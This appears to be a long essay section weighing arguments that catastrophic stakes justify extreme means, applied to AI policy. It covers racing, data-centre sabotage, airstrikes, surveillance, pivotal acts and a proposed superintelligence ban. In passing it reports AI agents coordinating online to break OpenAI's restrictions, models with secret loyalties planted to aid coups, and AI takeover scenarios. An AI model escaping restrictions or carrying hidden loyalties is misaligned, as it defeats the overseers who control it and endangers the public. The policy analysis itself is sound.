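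An absolute constraint against killing is hard to accept in every imaginable case. If killing one innocent person were certain to save everyone else on earth, many people would think it permissible. Some philosophers therefore hold that the constraint applies only up to a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 lives saved for each person killed. Killing a thousand people would then require saving ten million. If a trillion people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would meet that requirement, because it saves ten million lives in expectation. A threshold that counts expected future lives, even one this high, therefore gives almost no protection. To keep the constraint meaningful, the threshold must also require a high probability of success.

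Other moral theories rule out adding up small benefits across many people, and Heikkinen argues that several of them conflict with strong longtermism. In the example, each victim loses their life for certain, while each future person's chance of living rises by at most one in a million. On these theories, no number of such small gains outweighs the loss. Greaves and MacAskill object that one more British soldier in the Second World War also gave each other person only a tiny benefit, yet a Briton might have had a duty to fight. They concede that their examples do not involve passing up a chance to save many identified people. Killing such people differs even more from the soldier's case.

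### Supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer made the best-known attempt to say when a constraint may be overridden. He thought Britain was justified in bombing German cities early in the Second World War, when Britain seemed to be the last obstacle to Nazi rule over most of Europe, although he also called the bombing a crime. He named this situation a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Churchill. According to Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, a supreme emergency is an imminent threat of moral catastrophe, such as the extermination or enslavement of a people. Attacking civilians must also be the only way to prevent the catastrophe. Most of the bombing fails Walzer's test, since it continued long after Germany had lost any prospect of winning.

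Walzer thought that leaders facing an immeasurable evil could attack civilians without proof that the attacks would work. They would have to study the situation, take advice and then "wager" a definite crime against that evil. Primoratz rejects this because the leaders would be wagering other people's lives. He would allow attacks on civilians only to prevent a people from being exterminated or expelled from its land, and only with very strong reasons to believe that the attacks will work and that nothing else will.

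Even Walzer's looser conditions rule out nearly everything done in the earlier cases. The decline that the eugenicists predicted was about a century away, and Kaczynski's deadline was at least forty years off. Robespierre faced an imminent threat in 1793, but the people the Paris tribunal condemned in the summer of 1794 were already in prison, so the government had another way to stop them from doing harm.

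Critics worry more about who will invoke the exception. Stephen Nathanson argues that people tend to see any urgent threat as a supreme emergency. Many Americans felt that way after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Osama bin Laden's supporters probably felt the same way about the United States. C. A. J. Coady asks why states should have a licence that other groups lack, and concludes that nobody should have it. Primoratz answers that people facing extermination would not see the risk of others misusing the exception as a good reason to accept their fate. He is right about a people in that position, but Nathanson's worry remains serious because the Nazis also claimed that their enemies were about to destroy them.

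### Whether any case is left

The argument that decisive stakes can justify extreme means holds in a hypothetical case designed to support it. Here, an airliner is carrying two hundred passengers and, unknown to them, a disease that will kill everyone on earth if the plane lands. The authorities are certain of this and can stop the plane only by shooting it down. Only someone who thinks the constraint against killing is absolute would have to let it land.

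That example depends mostly on the word "certain". Yudkowsky imagined replying to such puzzles that a human being can never have the knowledge they describe, though he admitted that this seemed to him a dodge. The reply works better as an answer to what people should do in practice. If the danger is years away, other people have time to check the evidence, and there is usually also time for laws, treaties or arrests. If it is minutes away, nobody can check much, so the danger has to be plain for anyone to be justified in acting. Police officers who shoot a man about to release a deadly germ can justify it as ordinary defense of others, without a theory about humanity's future.

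A lone attacker or a secret group is in the worst position to know whether the stakes justify extreme means, because nobody outside can point out a mistake. A government has more information, but it can shut out critics, as China's did, leaving few demographers to challenge Song Jian. A body that shows its evidence to independent experts, and that a court or legislature can overrule, would be in the best position to judge. It would also be the least likely to need extreme means, since it could use the law.

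Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April 2026 after the attack on Sam Altman's home, likewise argues that people should rely on lawful force, which others can predict and avoid. He thinks unlawful violence would not save anyone from AI, however desperate the situation. One reader objected that states can be lawless too, and that Parliament was right to fight Charles I to defend rights the king had violated. Resistance to a tyrant can be justified without the argument from decisive stakes, because people whose government is killing them can see what is happening and do not have to rely on a forecast about everyone who will ever live.

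## Arguments about AI that could license reckless or authoritarian action

In November 2026 Paul Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that even a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as calling this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. When asked about the coming year alone in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk closer to 10% than 1%.

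This is the full belief in a decisive generation, but Christiano's request is fairly mild. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks could take six months to a year. Otherwise, he argues, an adversary could steal the methods of a company that later slowed down for safety, and then race ahead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano admits few people share this view.

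Other people who think the moment is decisive want very different things. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and concluded that the United States must stay ahead of China. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans. Others have proposed air strikes, sabotage or surveillance of everyone on earth. In judging any of these ideas, it helps to ask who decides, whether anyone can undo the decision, whose rights it affects, and what people lose if the premise is false.

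### Building it before a rival does

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 some of its staff left to found Anthropic, which describes its position as a bet that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, started xAI in 2023.

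The companies say in their defence that they can study the dangers of the most capable models only if they have them, and that governments listen to the leading companies. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead, but OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival qualified. Each company that entered the field to make it safer also gave the others another competitor to worry about.

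Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence would give the country that had it complete military dominance. He compared this advantage to that of the coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, which had far better technology and lost 292 people in a hundred-hour ground war while killing at least 20,000 Iraqis. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage. He also argued that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with obedient machines, and that no coup or popular uprising would ever remove him.

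Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead makes caution possible. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that it controlled its systems, whereas a country two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety". He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could gain so much by breaking it. He based his defence of American leadership on democracy, not on Americans having better values. He wrote that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants institutions that can correct mistakes. This defence is attractive, but he also wanted the United States to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, which would have no vote on them.

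*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) replies that this story helps create the race it describes. Once a government thinks its survival depends on getting there first, it will hurry even if nobody is close behind, and slowing down later will look like surrender. Deogin relies on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how governments handled ten supposed threats to humanity, from atomic energy to the loss of species. The great powers failed to deal with the threats they saw mainly as a contest between nations. They had at least partial success with others, including the ozone hole and biological weapons, after coming to see them as a danger to everyone. Ten overlapping cases can't establish much, and the ozone hole was also cheap to fix.

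To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose humans have a 30% chance of losing control of AI in a race and a 10% chance if everyone goes slowly. A country that races against a rival who would have gone slowly adds twenty percentage points to the risk for both. If the rival was going to rush anyway, the risk is about 30% whatever the country does, and racing affects only who is in charge if humans keep control. So the case for racing depends on knowing what the rival would do otherwise, and each country's preparations make the other more likely to rush.

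Aschenbrenner could answer that nobody should bet on the goodwill of the Chinese Communist Party, and his description of its record is accurate enough. But his case also requires that the winner can control what it builds. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, finds that they have held up better on computing and energy than on politics, and that research on deceptive behaviour in AI has weakened his optimism about safety. If he is wrong about control, winning the race doesn't help, and nobody could regain control of a superintelligence that had escaped.

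*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, goes further and calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" that could let the free world win the race and avoid extinction. The term comes from eschatology, the study of the end of the world, so the author has noticed the resemblance to older movements.

### Sabotage and air strikes

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence might let its owner find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could fire them. A nuclear power that believed this would have a strong reason to attack while it still could. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this incentive in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's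 bid for sole control of superintelligence, first by spying and cyberattacks and, if those fail, by bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

They argue in their defence that they are mostly describing a situation that already exists, since data centres are large, fragile and easy to find. They oppose a secret American crash programme because China would notice it and respond. To keep the peace, they suggest that states say in advance what they would attack and how, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections. A cyberattack that ruins a training run is also easier to recover from than most acts of war.

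The theory is weak because states would have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. A company training a model to design drugs uses much the same chips as one training a model to design weapons, so a bid for dominance would be harder to recognise than a missile launch. Intelligence officers would make the judgement in secret, probably in a hurry, and people whose hospitals or banks depended on the data centre would learn of it afterwards. If the officers were wrong, their state would have attacked a country that posed no threat.

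In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, to stop anyone from building superintelligence. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training.

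Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that would put advanced chips under international monitoring. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without that monitoring. They would also ban publishing research into more powerful AI methods. They support using sabotage and, if necessary, conventional strikes against a country that ignored every warning, even if it had nuclear weapons.

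Yudkowsky says he was describing how states enforce a law. He says he did not call for nuclear first strikes, and he rejects private violence against AI companies. Governments would announce the rule beforehand and apply it to themselves, so any country could avoid attack by not building the cluster. This differs from the Terror, when the accused often could not have known what would count as a crime. This defence is weaker for a country that never signed the treaty. The United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and any of the council's five permanent members could veto a strike on its own cluster.

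In Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia*, Émile Torres says that the reasoning behind the *Time* article amounts to preferring a nuclear war that kills five billion people to an AI that kills everyone. Most people would share that preference if AI were certain to kill everyone. But if a strike would remove only a 10% risk that AI kills all eight billion people alive, it would save 800 million lives on average. It would kill more than that on average if it had more than a 16% chance of starting a war that killed five billion. Counting future generations would favor the strike again, unless the war also made extinction more likely.

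So the proposal depends heavily on Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Christiano also expects disaster if nothing changes, but he puts the odds at around even, and at those odds the risk of war should weigh far more. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, who defends longtermism in the same article, says critics should look at what people propose and do instead of the most extreme version of their ideas. By that standard, Yudkowsky's treaty is much less alarming than his air strike, and a government could support the treaty without supporting the strike.

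### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asked readers to imagine that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be thousands of such people, and no police force could find them all in time. Bostrom suspected that some future technology, perhaps in biology, would make mass destruction similarly easy. If so, he argued, civilisation would almost certainly be devastated unless it became much better at stopping people before they acted.

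His most extreme illustration was a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around the neck. It would send video and sound to computers, which would alert human officers to anything suspicious. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how a government might abuse the system.

Bostrom did not recommend building a total surveillance system now. He wrote that his hypothesis gives a reason for much better policing and global governance, but that other reasons may outweigh it. He also warned that merely having the equipment for total surveillance ready is risky, because a later government could switch it on. Limits on who may see the recordings, and for what purpose, might reduce that risk.

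These qualifications are serious, but the main difficulty remains. People usually correct a bad policy by meeting, complaining and organising, and a government that records every conversation can prevent all three. Indian voters could punish Indira Gandhi for the sterilisation drive because enough of them could still talk to one another about it. If the dangerous technology never arrived, people would have given up their privacy for nothing, and they might have no way to get it back.

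The investor Peter Thiel thinks fear of catastrophe will lead to this kind of rule. In interviews and lectures in 2025, he said that a future tyrant, whom he calls the Antichrist, would take power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising peace and safety. The tyrant would then create a single world state that stopped technological progress. Thiel does not deny that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI are dangerous, but says that people who list such dangers usually leave out a permanent world tyranny, which he considers at least as likely. Bostrom, however, does count permanent tyranny as an existential risk.

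Thiel is right that frightened people accept controls they would otherwise refuse, but his prediction of a world state fits the evidence much less well. The United States and the Soviet Union had strong reason to fear nuclear war, but in 1946 they could not agree to put atomic energy under international control. Sears's evidence suggests that fear of a foreign rival usually outweighs fear for humanity. The emergency governments in France and India also each ruled only one country.

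Thiel's theory of the Antichrist can also serve as an argument from decisive stakes. If every rule on AI is a step towards eternal tyranny, no danger from AI could justify one. According to recordings obtained by *The Washington Post*, Thiel told an audience in San Francisco that the Antichrist of this century would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", and gave Yudkowsky as an example. When the columnist Ross Douthat pointed out that a world tyrant might want the surveillance tools Thiel had invested in, Thiel answered only that he did not think he was helping to build such a state.

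### One group acting for everyone

Some researchers have hoped that the first careful group to build a very powerful AI would use it to stop all the others from building one. They call this a "pivotal act". Yudkowsky's usual example, in 2022, was using an AI to destroy the world's advanced chips, though he said this only showed how powerful the AI would have to be and was not his actual plan. Defenders of such an act argue that one careful group cannot make the world safe if a careless one can build the same thing six months later.

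Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued the same year that even planning for a pivotal act does harm. Other companies and governments would have good reason to fear a group that intended to force its will on them, so they would hurry to catch up or try to shut it down. The group's staff would also trust each other less, because a few of them would decide for everyone. Critch preferred that researchers show the evidence of danger to outside institutions, which would then make and enforce the rules. Institutions are slow, which would not reassure people who expected disaster within months, but a group that cannot persuade anyone outside it should consider whether it is mistaken.

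In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why a few people might be enough to seize power with AI. Anyone who seizes a government today needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom may refuse. In July 1794 too few armed men stayed with Robespierre to save him. Machines that did the work of soldiers and officials would not desert if their makers had built them to obey one person. The paper also describes how insiders could plant secret loyalties in a model that an army later adopted, and how leaders could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

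They want companies and governments to forbid such uses in advance, check models for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems. These rules would also bind well-meaning leaders, who may feel they don't need them. The last proposal conflicts with some of the safety plans, because restricting a dangerous model to a few trusted people makes theft less likely but a coup easier. The single national project that Aschenbrenner expected would have the same effect, and an emergency would give its leaders an excuse to keep legislators and judges out.

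### Banning superintelligence by law

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would be drastic too. According to their summary, it would permanently outlaw AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also stop advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

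The sponsors defend the bill by pointing to an incident that came to light in July, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents got onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Casar says that no other industry sets its own safety limits, and that the bill would not pause all AI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that a few employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill.

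Critics say the bill covers far too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that it also forbids anyone to develop, own, fund or use a system with even one "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first trait listed is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can automate such research, which means the bill would outlaw products already in use. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, asked for "a more measured approach".

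The criticism is largely right about the wording. Loose definitions did harm in several of the earlier cases because officials could stretch them. But legislators can narrow the bill's list of traits before they vote, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who decides | Can anyone undo it? | Whose rights it affects | What people lose if the premise is false |
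|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build first | Companies and one government | Not once a superintelligence escapes | Everyone's, mostly without a vote | The safety of a slower pace |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rival governments, in secret | A cyberattack usually, a war never | Owners and users of data centres | Working infrastructure, perhaps peace |
| Treaty with air strikes | The states that sign | The treaty yes, the deaths no | Researchers, chip owners, people near the targets | AI's benefits, and lives if there is a strike |
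| Total surveillance | Whoever runs the system | Perhaps not | Everyone's | Privacy and the means to resist |
| Pivotal act | One company or laboratory | Probably not | Everyone's | Any say in what happens next |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, then a department and the courts | Yes, by repeal | AI developers and users | Some years of AI's benefits |

A statute also rests on force, since people who break it can go to prison. But unlike with coercion outside the law, legislators debate a statute in public, people know beforehand what it forbids, a court has to find that a particular defendant broke it, and opponents can campaign for its repeal. An engineer who thought the ban foolish could obey it and still say so, whereas the people near a bombed data centre would have no such choice.

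A law can follow proper procedure and still be unjust. Virginia gave Carrie Buck a hearing and the Supreme Court upheld her sterilisation, and France's National Convention voted for the Law of Suspects. But those laws took rights from people because of what officials thought they were. The ban would apply to what companies and engineers choose to build, and leave them free to vote, sue and publish.

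Repealing the ban later would not undo all the harm it had done. If AI would have produced new medicines during the pause, some patients would die waiting for them. Sanders acknowledged in a Senate speech in early December that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Ehrlich made a similar argument for population control, and left out the harm coercion would do if he was wrong. The ban would do much less harm than forced sterilisation, but its supporters should still give the public an estimate of that harm.

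In the same speech Sanders called AI "a national emergency". The words had no legal effect, because only the president can declare one (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). The bill had not moved since it went to a committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, but President Trump could still veto it.

A president could declare an emergency over AI without a majority vote in Congress. The declaration would give the president special powers that Congress has written into other laws, and the president could renew it every year. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote.

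## Whether fear of fanaticism leads people to ignore real dangers

Studying the Terror or Aum Shinrikyo may lead people to distrust anyone who says that time is short. This distrust could also lead to deaths, because some urgent warnings are true. People who dismiss a warning because it sounds like Robespierre or a doomsday prophet may do nothing while they could still prevent the disaster. This risk of complacency applies directly to AI, because powerful people already cite the history of fanaticism as a reason not to listen to warnings about it.

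### "Doomsday cult" as a dismissal

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the movement concerned about AI risk had "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". He copied a definition of millenarianism from Wikipedia and added bracketed notes identifying the coming transformation of society with the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events that could change the world with bans, air strikes and nuclear strikes. He added that California had also produced Peoples Temple and Heaven's Gate.

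An article from the Social Science Research Council lists the stages that religious and technological stories about the end of the world share, such as a prophecy, a time of trials and a climax in which humanity's survival is at stake. But one of its examples of the climax is an approaching asteroid, and an astronomer who had really found one would have to tell much the same story. The similarity may help predict how a movement will behave, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real.

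Alan Jacobs, who published notes on Andreessen's essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still objected that shouting "you're in a cult" does not answer whether it will. Andreessen did address the danger itself, arguing that AI is not alive and so has no goals. He also fairly asked what evidence would prove the worriers wrong. His passage about cults adds nothing to either point, and the label fits some optimists just as well. Andreessen called developing AI a "moral obligation" and wrote that if it replaced all human labour, the result would be a "material utopia". Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, applies the word "cult" to believers in superintelligence who think it will solve all of humanity's problems.

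Past predictions of doom are a better reason for doubt, since nearly all of them have failed. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, compares the AI warnings with a sermon of 1014, in which Archbishop Wulfstan of York told the English that the world was nearing its end. The world did not end, but Viking armies had been ravaging England for years, and by the end of 1016 a Danish king ruled it. Anyone who ignored Wulfstan altogether would have missed a real danger.

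The philosopher Neil Levy, writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, thinks that failed prophecies should make people somewhat more sceptical of new ones, because they show that humans enjoy stories about the end of the world. He suggests judging a prediction by how many experts accept it, what evidence they rely on and whether they act as if they believe it. Relatively few experts accepted Ehrlich's forecasts of famine, and most scientific papers of the 1970s that predicted a change in the climate predicted warming, not the ice age that scientists are popularly said to have expected. Levy thought it was probably too soon to judge the experts who fear AI.

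Sceptics have made mistaken forecasts too. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous" (Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*), though he accepts that AI has real dangers. The blogger he was addressing replied by reviewing Pinker's own forecasts (Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*). In 2022, for example, Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making simple errors, such as failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do the sum, and a later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow. These advances weaken any argument that relies on AI staying less capable than people, though they don't show that AI will kill anyone.

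### Hoaxes and panics

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", partly because no AI had escaped human control (Fortune (2025)). But few of the people he meant had expected that to happen so soon. *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of the time, had come out only four months earlier and gave 2027 as the single most likely year, as Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. That year had not yet come when Sacks spoke, so it was too early to say the forecast had failed.

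The dismissals became harsher in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", blamed a "sick conspiracy", and grouped the warnings with climate change and the Russia investigation. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, reports that other people spread false claims about Coxon's career. He considers extinction by 2030 absurd, but he defended Coxon and thought it useful to learn what people inside the companies believed.

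Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, makes a more careful case for asking who is giving the warning. Duncan argues that the community where many of these fears developed has a history of abusive experiments and sympathy for autocracy, and that this matters now that its former members want the public to trust them. That seems fair for claims outsiders have to take on trust, such as what an unreleased model can do, but it matters much less for claims they can test.

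So far the dismissals have not persuaded most Americans. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and another in which 60% thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers also said they took the risks seriously. Public complacency is therefore not the main problem at present, but a president who believes the danger is a hoax can do much to delay a response.

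### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The best evidence on this comes from tornado warnings, about three in four of which are false alarms in the United States. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used a regression on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare casualties in areas with higher and lower shares of false alarms, adjusting for factors such as the tornado's strength and how much warning people had. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's share of false alarms, a fairly typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

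Forecasters can't fix this just by issuing fewer warnings, because they would then miss more tornadoes. The economists estimated that the two effects roughly cancel out. They counted casualties but did not observe whether anyone had heard a warning and ignored it.

For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four surveys of more than 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States in the summer of 2016 and matched the answers to each county's warning record over the previous five years. Neither a county's share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. People did not seem to know their county's record, and, oddly, those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. But the surveys relied on what people remembered doing. Most of the counties also had very high shares of false alarms, averaging nearly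 90%, so there were few places with reliable warnings for comparison.

Other results are mixed. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which cutting false alarms did not significantly change how people responded to winter weather warnings. They also cite a survey by Trainor and colleagues in which a county's actual record of false alarms predicted whether people took protective action. Ripberger and colleagues, whom they cite too, found that both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the weather service. False alarms probably have some effect, but a smaller one than the story of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

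Tornado warnings are sometimes right, and people can see the damage. Nobody can build up a record of correct predictions of human extinction, so a false alarm about extinction from AI might do more lasting harm to trust. Still, years of warnings about AI do not seem to have numbed the public. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, observes that Coxon's message was not new and that people were finally scared enough to believe it.

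### Two warnings that people discounted

In November 1934 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that Germany's air force would match Britain's within a year. Stanley Baldwin, who became prime minister the following June, replied that the German force was not half as strong as Britain's and that Britain would keep a comfortable lead. In May 1935 Baldwin admitted that his estimate of the future had been "completely wrong". Britain expanded its air force during these years, but more slowly than Churchill wanted, and went to war in 1939 with fewer aircraft than Germany.

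Churchill was right that Germany was rearming, but Members of Parliament had some reason to discount his warnings. He had spent the early 1930s predicting the ruin of the empire if Indians gained a larger share in their own government, and he used much the same tone about Germany. Some of his figures for German aircraft were also too high. But his speeches about India were not evidence against German rearmament, and he was asking for more aircraft and stronger alliances, which a democracy could agree to without suspending anyone's rights.

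At the end of 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about patients with a disease like SARS, which had killed nearly 800 people in 2003. The police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours, and he died of COVID-19 a few weeks later. On 25 February 2020, Nancy Messonnier of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States and might severely disrupt daily life. The next day, President Trump said that the 15 known American cases would soon be "close to zero". By the end of May, the virus had killed more than 100,000 Americans.

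Many people outside the government were just as slow to take the virus seriously, even though China had shut down a city of eleven million people in January to contain it. SARS had faded, and the 2009 flu pandemic had been milder than officials feared, so past experience suggested that this outbreak would pass too. The people who raised the alarm were right about the danger, although many of them still disagree about whether long school closures were sensible.

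### Disasters that people prevented

Successful prevention can look like a false alarm. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, which meant that many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion worldwide on repairs, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the experts had invented the problem. But the fault was real, and in Sheffield a hospital computer that nobody had properly fixed miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

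It is less clear how much of the spending was necessary. Italy and South Korea did much less to prepare and also had few serious failures. They may have depended less on old software or benefited from foreign suppliers' repairs, but their experience suggests that fixing some systems after they broke would have been cheaper.

The evidence for ozone is better, because scientists understand the chemistry and can measure the results. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists simulated a world in which production of those gases had kept growing, and about two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. People who remember the scare but don't know about the simulation could easily think it was a false alarm.

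### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In early 1976 a flu virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that scientists then blamed for the pandemic of 1918, which had killed tens of millions. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Starting in October, clinics vaccinated about 45 million people, but the virus never spread beyond the base. The government stopped the campaign in December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that can be fatal. Researchers later estimated one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in all.

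Ford's advisers were right to worry in March, when nobody could rule out a pandemic and making enough vaccine would take months. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for deciding at the same time to make the vaccine and to give it to the whole country. Officials could have made the vaccine in the spring and waited to see whether anyone else caught the virus before starting the campaign. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, suggested stockpiling it that summer. The campaign went ahead in October, although there had been no outbreak anywhere for eight months.

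The campaign was voluntary, so it did far less harm than India's sterilisation drive in the same year. But officials learned from it that acting on a warning could hurt their careers. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, had pressed for the programme and lost his job soon after it ended.

### Doubting the danger and refusing the means

People can think a catastrophe is likely and still refuse to kill anyone to prevent it. Whether the danger exists is a question of fact, and someone with a terrible plan may still be right about it. The case for carrying out the plan also depends on whether it would work and what it would do to people.

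The two questions also need different amounts of evidence. In the invented example of convinced groups, people who thought extreme means were necessary were right only about 8% of the time. That is a good reason for them not to use violence, but an 8% chance that a danger is real is still a good reason to investigate it. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above one in a thousand. Similarly, it is worth spending a few minutes in the cellar after a tornado warning even if three in four warnings are false. So the history of fanaticism is a reason to demand much more evidence before hurting anyone because of a warning, but not a reason to ignore warnings.

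In practice, most people keep the two apart as far as violence is concerned. In one of the polls that Hashim and colleagues cite, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought it "almost certain" that AI will destroy humanity. That would be about 25 million 2024 voters, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. This may partly be because they don't fully believe it, as Levy suspects of many people who say they expect the end of the world. But some people with a professional stake in the question are restrained too. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He has responded by doing safety research at a company that builds AI.

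Belief in a danger and openness to extreme action are harder to separate in people's attitudes, since the Americans in Billet's survey who thought the end was near were also more open to such action. People can also deny a problem because they dislike a proposed remedy. Andreessen treated calls for air strikes as a reason to doubt the motives of people who warned about AI, although a bad proposal is little evidence about whether the danger is real.

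The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this kind of reasoning in 2014. They showed Americans the same scientific forecast of global warming with one of two policies for dealing with it. Only 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast when the policy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. Democrats' answers about the climate did not depend on the policy, but in another experiment supporters of gun control played down the threat from violent burglars when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. If people reason about AI in the same way, each call for air strikes on data centres will lead some people who hate the idea to conclude that AI is safe.

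## Safeguards against harm done in the name of urgency

People who hate a proposed remedy tend to doubt the danger, so a movement that rules out extreme means in advance may find people more willing to listen. Such rules also protect everyone else if the movement is wrong. But almost any rule that slows down a fanatic also slows down someone who has correctly foreseen a disaster.

### Rules for people and movements

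The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He also advised readers who agree with him not to be fanatical, since preventing such a catastrophe is not humanity's only priority, and not to take irreversible steps on their own. Ord warned that people start to feel entitled to do whatever it takes when the stakes are immense and others are slow to act. He thought they must never give in to that feeling, partly because one person without integrity could discredit the whole cause.

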